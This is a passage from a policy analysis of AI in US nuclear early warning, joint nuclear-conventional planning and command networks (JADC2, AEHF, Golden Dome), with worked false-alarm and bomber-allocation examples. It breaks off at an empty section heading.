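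Physics Today reports that Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he expected an American first strike to involve a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because the radars could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. The small number of missiles was not conclusive either, because American war plans by 1983 included limited nuclear options. In a regional war that mixed nuclear with conventional strikes, an officer might expect to see only a handful of missiles. Petrov was right, but the same reasoning would be less safe against the kind of force that planners now want to build.

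### How much an alarm proves

Some invented numbers show why independent confirmation matters so much. Suppose that during any one period the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without one. If *p* is the prior chance of attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the chance that an alarm is real is

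*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

In 100 million periods there would be 1,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 990 of them but would also raise about 100,000 false alarms. Two sensors that failed independently would agree on a false attack only about 100 times. If the same software processed both sensors' data and created the same false attack in both in 1 of every 10,000 periods, they would agree on a false attack about 10,000 times.

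| Evidence | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Two sensors with shared software agree | 980 | 10,100 | 9% |

The shared error is ten times rarer than a single sensor's false alarms, yet it removes most of the benefit of a second sensor. Improving the sensors hardly helps. If each sensor's own false-alarm rate fell tenfold, an alarm from both would still mean only about a 9 percent chance of attack, because nearly all the remaining joint false alarms would come from the software.

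The prior probability of an attack matters just as much. In a severe crisis, when the prior might be 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from one sensor would mean about a 50 percent chance of attack. No sensor can supply that prior, because it depends on a political judgement, like the one Petrov made, about what the other side is likely to do.

### AI in early warning

Current proposals would use AI where data from the sensors are combined. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect this to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

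Such software could create the common error in the calculation above. If one model cleans up both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw in it could put the same phantom missile in both. If the program uses a satellite alarm to decide how closely to examine the radar data, it may also accept a faint echo that it would otherwise have discarded, and present it as confirmation. The operator would see one picture with one confidence score. In June 1980 the mismatch between screens helped reveal the fault, and a system built to produce a single consistent picture would remove that clue.

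There is also a good case that AI could make false alarms less dangerous. It can compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and it can spot unusual readings that point to a broken sensor, as Agahi notes. Messmer argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. SAC's crews started their engines in under two minutes. A program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct feeds within seconds might have kept them in their barracks, but only if SAC's procedures had required the duty officer to wait for the result.

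The incidents suggest that AI would help with some errors more than others. A fixed rule that compared outgoing messages with incoming data was enough to catch the 1980 fault, without AI. The 1979 scenario was a realistic simulation, so a model that looked for realistic attacks might have classified it as real unless it also checked the sensors. The 1983 alarm is the most promising case for machine learning, because telling sunlight from rocket exhaust is a pattern-recognition task. But the model would need to have been trained on that rare combination of sun and cloud, or something close to it.

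The lack of training data is therefore a serious obstacle. Warning centres have recorded thousands of test launches and false indications, but never a nuclear attack. Engineers can estimate from experience how often a system raises a false alarm in peacetime, but they need simulations to estimate how well it would recognise an attack. Messmer points out that data from nuclear crises are also scarce, and that a model trained on other crises could misinterpret a nuclear one.

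Testing is difficult for the same reason. With the invented numbers, the shared error would have to be rarer than about 1 in 114,000 before agreement between the sensors meant that an attack was more likely than not. To show this with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 340,000 independent trials without one such error. At the rate of duty officers' calls in 1979 and 1980, collecting that many real events would take more than 130 years. Simulated trials are much quicker, but they cover only the situations their designers thought of.

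One way to avoid this is to process each sensor's data separately, with different software and training data, and to keep a direct feed to each command post that no model has altered. NORAD did something similar after the June alarms, when it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, but it lost some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. Planners who want one fused picture would face the same trade-off.

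Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as tightly coupled, so that a detected launch leads to an analysis of its path and software can then quickly reorder the target list. If nuclear and conventional missions share a plan, as they already share some satellites, a false alarm could change both before anyone found the error. Hart and Goldwater recommended in 1980 that the people who decide whether the country is under attack should remain separate from those who respond. Software that links sensors to the target list would make that separation harder to keep.

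### Deliberate false signals

The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were unintentional, but Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, considers what might happen if someone caused one deliberately. In a "catalytic" nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear-armed states into fighting each other. Cold War strategists worried that a small nuclear power might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union. Johnson argues that an attacker no longer needs nuclear weapons to do it, because it could interfere with early-warning satellites and radars through cyberspace. Less sophisticated groups probably cannot carry out such an operation today, but he expects AI to make it easier. He also argues that leaders who are overloaded with information tend to fall back on fast, intuitive judgements.

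Johnson's example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry then denied the report. This shows that a forgery can provoke a minister into making a public threat, which is far short of a launch. No catalytic nuclear war has happened. To fool a well-designed warning system, an attacker would have to deceive several different sensors in a consistent way.

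Shared AI processing could make the attacker's work easier by leaving one target instead of several. Fake news and false sensor data could also reinforce each other. In the invented example, a forged threat might convince leaders that the chance of attack had risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. They would then put the probability that a single alarm was real at 50 percent instead of 1 percent, even though the sensor had not changed.

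An attacker might also want a real warning to be dismissed as false. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray, erroneous data had come first. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

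## Planning US nuclear and conventional operations together

US Strategic Command is trying to connect its nuclear plans with the regional commands' plans for conventional war. In August 2025 it carried out a gap analysis, comparing what joint planning requires with what staffs and forces can already do. That year it also held four exercises, under the names Giant Dragon and Night Blue, with Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war with China. In 2026 it has been working with European Command too. No results are public, and there is no public sign that AI planned any part of the exercises.

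The Senate Armed Services Committee asked Admiral Richard Correll, now the head of Strategic Command, how he would help the regional commands plan for theatre nuclear weapons. In his written answers for an October 2025 confirmation hearing, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he said he would concentrate on "integrating and synchronizing" their campaign plans and the contingency plans that involve nuclear planning.

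Nuclear and conventional missions already share a commander at the level of aircraft and crews. Strategic Command's air component, at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, is responsible for both kinds of strike, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its commander also heads Air Force Global Strike Command, which supplies the bombers and the land-based intercontinental missiles. Coordinating with the regional headquarters, which have their own staffs and priorities, is harder.

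The main reason for the effort is that Washington now has to deter two large nuclear powers at once. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's senior civilian for nuclear deterrence, told Congress in March 2026 that American nuclear forces must be able to deter both, even during a large conventional war against one of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The requirement also affects conventional planning, since a bomber in use over the Pacific isn't available to deter Russia. At a hearing later that month, Correll called deterring several nuclear competitors simultaneously part of his command's "fundamental challenge," according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). His earlier written answers also raised the possibility of coordinated aggression by more than one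 of them.

Planners also worry about how a regional war might turn nuclear. In an August 2026 paper, the conservative Heritage Foundation put Russia's advantage over NATO in non-strategic nuclear weapons at roughly ten to one. It argued that Moscow, if it were losing a conventional war, might believe it could escalate at acceptable risk. The ratio doesn't establish what Russian leaders believe.

Conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces too. At the hearing with Kadlec, Correll expressed concern about the vulnerabilities exposed by Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian strategic forces, in which cheap drones hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Nuclear planners who rely on bombers therefore have to consider who is defending the airfields.

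### From an objective to a plan

A military plan starts with an objective. Staff then develop options, allocate forces to them, check for conflicts, present the results to leaders and revise the plan as circumstances change. AI could contribute at every step, though officials have said much more about its potential uses than its current ones.

Correll's written answers list the factors that should shape military advice on using strategic forces: the president's objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using or not using them, and the effect on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. Only the posture of the forces is easy for a computer to count. Before software can plan for an objective such as "persuade China to stop", someone has to translate it into something measurable, perhaps closing three airfields for two days, and whoever does that decides a good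 deal of the plan.

AI can help with the information that objectives are based on. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll told an intelligence conference in Tampa, Florida, in August 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst can. He added that AI wargaming systems can quickly model missions in support of leaders' objectives. He also warned that commanders should expect any conflict to spread far beyond the fighting, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026). That makes objectives harder to write, because a bomber flight meant to warn Beijing will also be watched in Moscow and Seoul.

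Officials want speed most in developing options. Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in November 2024 that if the president wanted something done, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes him at length. Cotton said he didn't want a WOPR, the computer that almost starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. In October 2024, he had said that the command was developing decision-support tools that used AI under human leadership.

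Nearly two years later, Correll was still describing what such tools can do. He told the Tampa audience that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology, because programmes often fail to mature and agencies keep their intelligence data separate. This fits Scharre and Depp's judgement that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority than other military uses.

Saltini and colleagues are more confident that advanced AI is already entering the nuclear system. They call integration "highly likely" and expect AI to recommend courses of action "within moments". Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak support for a claim about war planning, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads, and Anthropic's project evaluated its model's performance and risks on nuclear subjects. Strategic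 Command's own statements, which the same primer summarises, are better evidence. According to the primer, the command regards AI as essential for several purposes, including "tighter integration of nuclear and conventional capabilities". This is an official ambition, and doesn't show that the command has a working system.

The nearest public experiment was DASH 3, an Air Force battle management trial in Las Vegas described in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Seven teams, six of them from industry, worked with American, Canadian and British operators on tools that generate courses of action with several possible paths. The trial took place at an unclassified site, which suggests it was far removed from real nuclear plans.

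Options produced faster also need checking. Suppose a program produces three options in two minutes, each with 40 missions, and an officer needs three minutes to review each mission. The review would take one officer six hours, or twelve officers half an hour. The staff could meet Cotton's target of a couple of minutes only if they reviewed the options after the president had seen them, or if they had checked most of the pieces before the crisis began.

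To allocate forces, the staff must know which ones are ready. Cotton said AI could help with this. Saltini and colleagues list automatic reporting of nuclear forces' status among the functions of modern command systems. Such reporting can use fixed rules, but machine learning is more useful for predicting which forces will be ready next week. At the Air Force panel that TWZ covered in 2025, Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force proposed using past data to predict when NC3 systems would need maintenance.

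Computers are well suited to checking for conflicts between missions, as planners found in the 1960s with arrival times. With 200 conventional missions, there are 19,900 pairs that might conflict. Adding ten nuclear missions creates another 2,045 pairs, of which 2,000 combine a nuclear mission with a conventional one. A computer can check every pair for conflicts in airspace, timing and radio frequencies.

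Coordinating the use of frequencies is a particular weakness. A conventional unit that jams enemy radars may also jam a link that a nuclear bomber needs. Correll told the committee that the military had not adequately integrated electronic warfare into its operational plans. He described a new planning application, Electromagnetic Battle Management-Joint, as a major milestone, and said his command was building an "automated and AI-ready" tool to give a fuller picture of the electromagnetic environment.

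Secrecy makes the checks harder than the arithmetic alone would. If conventional planners are not allowed to see the nuclear missions, a program with access to both can still warn them to avoid a route. But each warning reveals something about the nuclear plan, and a planner who gets enough of them could work out where the bombers will fly.

American officials promise human control most firmly at the step where options are presented to leaders. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, then responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, told the 2025 panel that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. This addresses the fear of a machine launching missiles, but the president can choose only among the options presented. Saltini and colleagues report that software in command centres already helps to present options and their consequences when time is short. If a future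 program generates 500 plans and displays the three with the highest scores, the president will not see the other 497. Scoring plans by the probability of destroying a deep bunker will favour nuclear weapons, because they do that well. The program might therefore leave out a conventional strike that merely blocked the entrances, even though that might have been enough.

Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command gave the panel a different reason for keeping a human in the loop. AI is only as good as its data, he said, and if the data were corrupt, there would be no way to tell whether the output was right. But an officer who sees only that output could not tell either, and would need something like the direct sensor feeds that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

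### Revising the plan

AI could change how plans are revised more than any other part of planning. Saltini and colleagues describe "adaptive targeting", in which software takes in new intelligence and ranks targets by threat, importance and position. It could recommend sending a submarine or aircraft against a new target, then use satellite images of the damage to update the list. In their account, the software reorders the list automatically, but targeting officers approve changes before anyone carries them out.

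The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes four hypothetical futures, written for an April 2025 workshop of more than 60 officials, engineers and civil society experts. In one of the calmer futures, nuclear states use AI widely for warning, planning and logistics but prohibit it from altering or recommending nuclear target lists on its own. In another, they restrict it to support work such as maintenance and route planning. In the future called "AI Arms Race", software updates nuclear target lists in real time. The scenarios were prompts for discussion and are not evidence that any of these rules would work, but they do show that specialists saw restricting AI's role in changing target lists as a possible limit.

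That line would be difficult to apply to a joint plan. Suppose software may retarget conventional missiles but not nuclear ones, and it reassigns a conventional missile that was aimed at a radar on a nuclear bomber's route. The nuclear target list is unchanged, but the bomber can no longer reach its target safely. A ban that covered only nuclear targets would miss this, so the conflict check would have to block changes to any conventional strike that a nuclear mission depended on until a person had reviewed them.

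Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, reports in *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025) that NC3 operators are reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrust the quality of the data. He nevertheless expects AI to "seep into" planning and the development of courses of action. The risk is that conventional planners may adopt a tool for ordinary reasons and, once they share a plan with nuclear planners, the tool's output becomes part of the nuclear plan without anyone having approved it for that purpose.

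### Twenty bombers

Nuclear and conventional missions compete most directly when they need the same aircraft. B-2 and B-52 bombers can carry nuclear or conventional weapons, and in June 2025 B-2s dropped conventional bombs on Iran's nuclear sites. If a commander had 20 bombers, and the nuclear plan held back 6 while the conventional plan required 16, the commander would be 2 bombers short.

If the nuclear reserve is a fixed limit, the software can assign at most 20 − 6 = 14 bombers to conventional missions, so two missions go unflown, however important they are.

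The staff could instead tell the software to treat the reserve as a cost. Let *a* be the cost of leaving one conventional mission unflown, and *b* the cost of having one bomber too few in the reserve. The software then looks for the division of the 20 bombers that makes the total as small as possible:

*a* × (unflown missions) + *b* × (bombers missing from the reserve)

Moving a bomber from the reserve to a conventional mission avoids a penalty of *a* but adds a penalty of *b*. The software therefore moves both of the disputed bombers if *a* is larger and neither if *b* is larger. If the staff decide that losing a second bomber from the reserve is worse than losing the first, the software may move only one.

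| Instruction to the software | Conventional missions flown | Nuclear reserve |
|---|---|---|
| The reserve is a fixed limit | 14 | 6 |
| A missing reserve bomber costs more than an unflown mission | 14 | 6 |
| The first missing reserve bomber costs less than an unflown mission, the second costs more | 15 | 5 |
| A missing reserve bomber costs less than an unflown mission | 16 | 4 |

All four answers are correct for the instructions given. The bombers, the targets and the quality of the software are the same throughout.

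Finding a value for *b* is much harder than solving the problem. Suppose the staff decide that being one bomber short in a nuclear crisis would be as bad as leaving 200 conventional missions unflown. If the chance of needing that bomber is 1 percent, the expected loss from not having it is 2 missions, and the software keeps it in reserve. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 0.2 missions, and the software assigns the bomber to the conventional war. The answer changes at 0.5 percent. Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war that precisely, and the figure of 200 is a judgement about what a country is willing to risk. Elected leaders should make that judgement, but in practice a contractor might have entered the figure in a settings file years earlier.

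A fixed limit is useful because everyone can see it and somebody is accountable for it, but it can still be wrong. The limit of 6 may come from an old plan. If the two unflown missions would have prevented a conventional defeat, keeping the reserve intact might make nuclear war more likely.

Treating the reserve as a cost creates a different danger once the war is under way. As the fighting gets worse, conventional missions become more urgent. If the staff raise *a* but forget to adjust *b*, the software will use up the nuclear reserve just as the nuclear danger is growing. They could avoid this by linking the reserve to warning data. But then a worrying report might raise the requirement from six bombers to ten, and four aircraft would leave the conventional campaign to load nuclear weapons. An enemy watching the airfields could take that as preparation for a nuclear attack, even though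 no leader had decided to send that signal and the report might have been false.

Software can be more useful before anyone has to make this trade. It might find that two of the targets can wait until the following night, or that ships can strike them with missiles. If the 20 bombers come from a fleet of 25, of which 80 percent are fit to fly, raising that share to 88 percent would supply all 22. A good planning tool would search for such solutions first. If it found none, it would show the president or the responsible commander the remaining choice between leaving the two targets unattacked and keeping a smaller reserve.

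### The case for joint planning

Supporters argue first that a joint plan gives a president more believable choices. Suppose an enemy destroys an American air base with one small nuclear weapon. If the only nuclear response prepared is a large attack, the enemy may expect the president not to use nuclear weapons at all. A joint plan could include a conventional strike on the unit that fired the weapon, a limited nuclear response, or both. In his written answers, Correll makes a similar case for conventional hypersonic missiles, which he says could hit distant and well-defended targets "without escalating to nuclear use". He wants them to help encourage restraint and control escalation.

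Joint planning could also help forces keep fighting after a limited nuclear attack. Aircraft would need other airfields, and troops would need routes around contaminated ground. If the enemy knows that the campaign will continue, it has less to gain from using a nuclear weapon. AI could be valuable here because a staff that has lost its main base must reassign hundreds of missions quickly. But the AI would have much worse data than before the attack, which would have destroyed sensors and communications and perhaps killed some of the people who knew which aircraft had survived.

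The argument about time is sound only for some crises. When missiles are in flight, some options remain possible only within certain time windows, as TWZ notes. Cutting the preparation of options from two hours to a few minutes could then let leaders make a considered choice instead of using whichever plan already exists. In a slower conventional war, the same saving would give leaders almost two more hours, but they would benefit only if they used the time to think. A commander might instead attack sooner, and an enemy that expected this would speed up its own decisions.

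### Whether it lowers the nuclear threshold

The strongest doubts about joint planning concern its effect on human judgement. When planners list nuclear and conventional weapons together, with the same columns for arrival time and expected damage, a nuclear strike can start to look like an ordinary way to hit a difficult target. Years of exercises could reinforce that view. A president's advisers might then recommend nuclear use earlier than they would if it required a separate plan and discussion. An enemy that expected this would have one more reason to mistake a conventional raid for the start of a nuclear attack.

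Supporters reply that joint planning raises the adversary's threshold for nuclear use, which they consider the most important one. Kadlec says the arsenal exists to stop China from using nuclear weapons or nuclear threats to get its way, not to win a nuclear war. If the United States can absorb a limited nuclear strike, continue the war and respond in proportion, China has less reason to launch one.

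Both arguments can be right at once, as another invented example shows. An enemy is losing a conventional war and considers firing a nuclear weapon. If it fires, the United States backs down with probability *s* and the enemy gains 10. Otherwise, the enemy loses 20. If it waits, the United States attacks the enemy's nuclear forces first with probability *q*, and the enemy loses 40. The expected value of firing is 10*s* − 20(1 − *s*), and the expected value of waiting is −40*q*.

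| Situation | *s* | *q* | Value of firing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint planning | 50% | 5% | −5 | −2 |
| Joint planning, enemy slightly more afraid of attack | 30% | 10% | −11 | −4 |
| Joint planning, enemy much more afraid of attack | 30% | 30% | −11 | −12 |

Without joint planning, the enemy prefers waiting to a nuclear strike by a margin of 3. Joint planning makes a strike less likely to work, and in the middle row this widens the margin to 7, as supporters expect. In the last row the strike is just as unpromising, but the enemy fires anyway because waiting looks even worse. The dispute is therefore about whether joint planning makes a strike look worse to the enemy by more than it makes waiting look worse. Exercises can test whether two American staffs coordinate well, but they can't measure either effect, because both depend on what leaders in Beijing or Moscow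 believe.

Some of Correll's other answers could add to the fear. He wrote that American forces should include weapons that preserve "strategic ambiguity regarding conventional or nuclear capabilities". This is hard to reconcile with his hope that conventional hypersonic missiles will keep a conflict below the nuclear level. If an enemy can't tell which kind of weapon is coming, a conventional missile loses much of its value as a sign of restraint. He also opposed a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, arguing that uncertainty helps deter large conventional, chemical and biological attacks. That may be true, but the same uncertainty gives an enemy reason to fear waiting.

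The Heritage Foundation paper suggests that, during the transition, adversaries may feel they must attack before the American-led coalition gains the upper hand. It calls this a "reverse Davidson window", after the US admiral who warned that China was preparing to be able to seize Taiwan by 2027. If this is right, even a change that would eventually strengthen deterrence could be dangerous while it was incomplete.

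The United States could reduce the fear without giving up joint planning. It could approve nuclear and conventional options separately, even if the same staff prepared both, and leave nuclear options out of routine comparisons unless a leader asked for them. It could also tell rivals which bomber movements belong to conventional exercises. These measures would slightly reduce the speed that makes AI attractive to planners, and rivals might not believe what they were told about bomber movements during a war.

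### Allied versions

Allies face the same problem, but weapons and authority are divided differently among them. NATO has the longest experience with this. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe, and some allied air forces have aircraft that can carry them. Other allies can supply conventional escorts and radar suppression, a role NATO has called SNOWCAT. Correll describes the bombs as an essential political and military link between Europe and North America. A mission in an allied aircraft would need the consent of both the US government and the government that owned the aircraft.

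Britain has its own nuclear weapons, all of them on submarines, so it has had little need to share aircraft between nuclear and conventional missions. In June 2025, however, the government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission. The fighters could carry American bombs and would also be useful in a conventional war, so Britain would face a small version of the bomber problem. The British government can decide on its own to use its submarines' missiles, but it could not do the same with the American bombs.

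South Korea has no nuclear weapons and hosts no American ones. It and the United States use the Nuclear Consultative Group, which they created in 2023, to plan how South Korean conventional forces could support an American nuclear operation. South Korea would therefore share the work and much of the danger of retaliation, but the American president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In his answers, Correll also mentioned staff talks with Britain and deterrence dialogues with Japan and Australia. He reported that allies in the Indo-Pacific rely on American protection but want a stronger ability to deter theatre nuclear escalation.

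At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Jack Reed warned that allies' confidence in that protection was eroding and that some in Asia were openly reconsidering their own nuclear options. Joint planning shows allies more clearly how the United States might defend them and gives them a role in that defence, but it can't assure them that a president would accept the risk.

Allied forces also complicate the software's task. Saltini and colleagues report that Cotton has described AI as central to sharing information quickly with allies. A shared system could count allied aircraft and missiles as available. If South Korean missiles could strike two of the 16 conventional targets in the bomber example, the American shortage would disappear. It would return if Seoul judged the strikes too closely connected to a nuclear operation and refused to take part.

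## Connecting nuclear and conventional command networks

Nuclear and conventional forces have mostly kept separate networks, so carrying out a joint plan in wartime requires connections that move data and orders between them. The Pentagon's main effort to build those connections is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which aims to link sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, whichever service owns them. The Pentagon set out the goals in 2019. In 2023 it added data-sharing with allies and renamed the effort Combined JADC2 (CJADC2).

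GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes JADC2 as a concept, not a single system, meant to guide what the services build and buy. It responds to a problem in today's operations centres, where information arrives on several displays from systems that can't exchange data. Analysts turn from screen to screen, typing what they read into another system. This is usually called the "swivel chair" approach.

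### Sense, make sense, act

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions: sense, make sense and act. If a ship's radar picks up an aircraft, sensing means putting the radar track on a network where others can see it. Making sense means combining the track with other information, such as an intercepted radio call, to work out whose aircraft it is and what it may do next. Acting means sending an order to whichever fighter or missile battery is best placed, even if it belongs to another service.

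The strategy would use AI mostly at the "make sense" stage. Machines would pull data directly from sensors and combine them without anyone retyping them, and AI would speed up the commander's decisions. Planning and decision-support software would then help at the "act" stage. Faster analysis is of little use if commanders still wait hours for permission, so the strategy also includes "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", which would give a commander permission in advance to take certain steps if certain events occurred. In 1959, General Twining wanted much the same for atomic operations.

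The strategy also tells junior commanders to keep acting on their superior's intent when communications fail. Nuclear forces follow nearly the opposite rule, which *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, calls "always/never": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never be usable without that order. A shared network would have to serve both a destroyer captain who can keep fighting when communications fail and a bomber crew that must not use its nuclear weapons until it receives an order.

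The fourth of JADC2's five "lines of effort" is to integrate nuclear command and communications. The public summary covers this in one sentence, which says it will happen "where appropriate". The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Comprehensive C2 Architecture Clean Sheet Study* (2022), requested by Strategic Command and the Air Force's nuclear staff, gives more detail. It found that JADC2 systems could support both nuclear and conventional operations in monitoring, assessing, analysing, predicting, planning and reporting. Nuclear and conventional command could also share some capabilities for deciding and directing, but nuclear command would need some of its own to support the president.

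The same study found that JADC2 had no use cases for conventional-nuclear integration, even though this was its fourth line of effort. A use case describes who would use a system, in what situation and for what purpose. The programme was concentrating on getting data from sensors to weapons quickly, and had done little for the headquarters that would have to compare courses of action.

### Where the programmes stand in 2026

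In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon had a "minimum viable" version of CJADC2, which had grown out of a series of data-sharing experiments (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Fourteen months later, GAO found that the services were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation, and that the Pentagon had no framework for directing the investment or measuring progress. The Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the work in fiscal 2025. Officials named overly strict secrecy rules as a serious obstacle to sharing data, but didn't know of anyone working on the problem. The programme's leaders told the auditors it was beyond their remit. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open.

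In April 2026, The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026) still called CJADC2 a cornerstone of American plans for working with allies. The Army is building its own part, Next Generation Command and Control, which GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) examined in August. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, the Army requested about $3.3 billion for it in fiscal 2026 and hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but has neither a full cost estimate nor a detailed schedule. The request for this one service's network was more than twice what the Pentagon had requested for all CJADC2 activities a year earlier, which suggests that the budget categories are not very informative.

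NC3 modernisation is a separate and larger undertaking. The Congressional Research Service reports an official estimate of $154 billion for running and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034. The equivalent figure for 2019 to 2028 was $77 billion, according to the trade publication C4ISRNet. The number of systems is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of 250, while Gebara (2026) told Congress in April that there were over 150, in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*.

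Some of the replacements are arriving. In 2025 the Pentagon completed its move from the 1980s Milstar communications satellites to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites, first launched in 2010. A contractor has bought five aircraft for the programme that will replace the president's airborne command post, and began flight tests in August 2025. Replacements for the aircraft that can relay launch orders to land-based missiles are further behind. The Air Force took over responsibility for replacing those aircraft from the Navy only in November 2025, and Gebara described the work as early planning.

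The conventional network that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is supposed to join is still fragmented. Most arguments for and against connecting the two networks concern a proposed design, but they already share a good deal of equipment.

### From a satellite to an order

In a hypothetical regional war, an enemy truck launches a missile toward an American air base. The missile may carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. The table traces the warning through the system, based on descriptions of American equipment by Hays and the Congressional Research Service.

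| Stage | Conventional use | Nuclear use | Shared equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An infrared satellite detects the rocket's heat | Alerts missile defences and the base | Alerts the national warning centres | Satellite and ground stations |
| Radars track the missile | Guides interceptors | Confirms the satellite's report | Many of the radars |
| Staffs see the track on their screens | Regional headquarters looks for the truck | Senior officers hold a conference call | The data, and the Pentagon's command centre |
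| Someone decides | Regional commander orders an air strike on the truck | President decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Possibly the analysis behind both decisions |
| The order goes out | Ordinary military message | Short coded emergency message, sent by several routes at once | AEHF satellites and some terminals |
| A crew carries it out | Crew follows its rules of engagement | Two people check the order against sealed codes | Little, except aircraft that can do either job |

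JADC2 would change the middle of this table most. Today, an officer at the regional headquarters might find the truck by comparing the satellite's report with drone video on another screen. In a joined network, software would make the comparison, propose a location and suggest an aircraft to attack the truck. Nuclear staffs could see the same analysis.

Nuclear and conventional networks overlap most at the top of the table and less toward the weapon. Most of the nuclear safeguards are at the bottom: coded orders, two-person checks, and electronic locks on most of the warheads. These protect well against an unauthorised launch, but they can't stop a properly authorised order that a president gave because of wrong information.

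### Which satellites will separate

AEHF satellites carry nuclear orders over links that are hard to jam and can keep working through a nuclear war. Hays writes that in practice they have mainly carried conventional communications. An enemy trying to cut off an American fleet in a conventional war would therefore have good reason to attack a satellite that the president might also need to send nuclear orders.

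The Space Force plans to divide this work between two successors, Evolved Strategic Satcom (ESS) for nuclear command and a separate family of systems, Protected Tactical Satcom, for conventional forces. It awarded a $2.8 billion contract for the first two ESS satellites in July 2025 and expects ESS to replace AEHF by the 2030s. Until then, nuclear and conventional forces will continue to share AEHF. Sharing could also return after the split, because a commander whose own satellites are being jammed will want to borrow capacity on the ones that still work.

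Early warning is harder to separate into nuclear and conventional systems. The current infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), detect a rocket's heat but not its warhead, so the president and the crew of a missile-defence battery rely on the same detection. Their successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared, will work on the same principle. An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service called it a "bridge" to a larger number of satellites in lower orbits. With more satellites, an enemy would have to destroy more of them to blind the United States, but nuclear and conventional warning would still depend on the same system.

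It is also unclear how far to trust the newer satellites. SBIRS and AEHF have passed a secret certification process to show that they perform exactly as intended even under attack. The Pentagon is launching satellites into low orbit faster than it can decide how to certify them. Hays notes that an SBIRS report alone might be enough to wake the president, and asks how much weight a report from uncertified sensors should have. Software that combined both into a single track would need settings that determine how much weight each receives.

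### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, would tie the networks together more closely. President Trump ordered work on it in January 2025 and put its cost at $175 billion that May. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines are still burning. For an intercontinental missile, that phase lasts only about three to five minutes. The shield would therefore need an extreme form of the integration JADC2 is meant to provide, with different services' sensors and interceptors working as one system and very little time for anyone to approve a shot.

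Golden Dome would share sensors with the nuclear warning system. The January 2025 order called for faster deployment of the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, which Hays lists among the new sources of missile warning. He also describes a possible future in which AI assigns tracking tasks among American and allied radars, so that one battery can fire at a missile that only another country's radar can see. Better tracking could also show the president sooner that a missile is heading for an airfield rather than Washington.

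But it makes sense to set missile-defence software to react early, on weak evidence, and to require much stronger evidence before telling the president that an attack is under way. Firing at a false target wastes an interceptor and perhaps alarms whoever sees the launch, while retaliating against an attack that isn't happening starts a nuclear war. Missile defence and nuclear command could share raw sensor data safely enough. If they also shared the defence software's classification of that data, a threshold that engineers chose for interceptors would shape the nuclear warning and create a shared error like the one in the false-alarm calculation above.

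### The case for joining the networks

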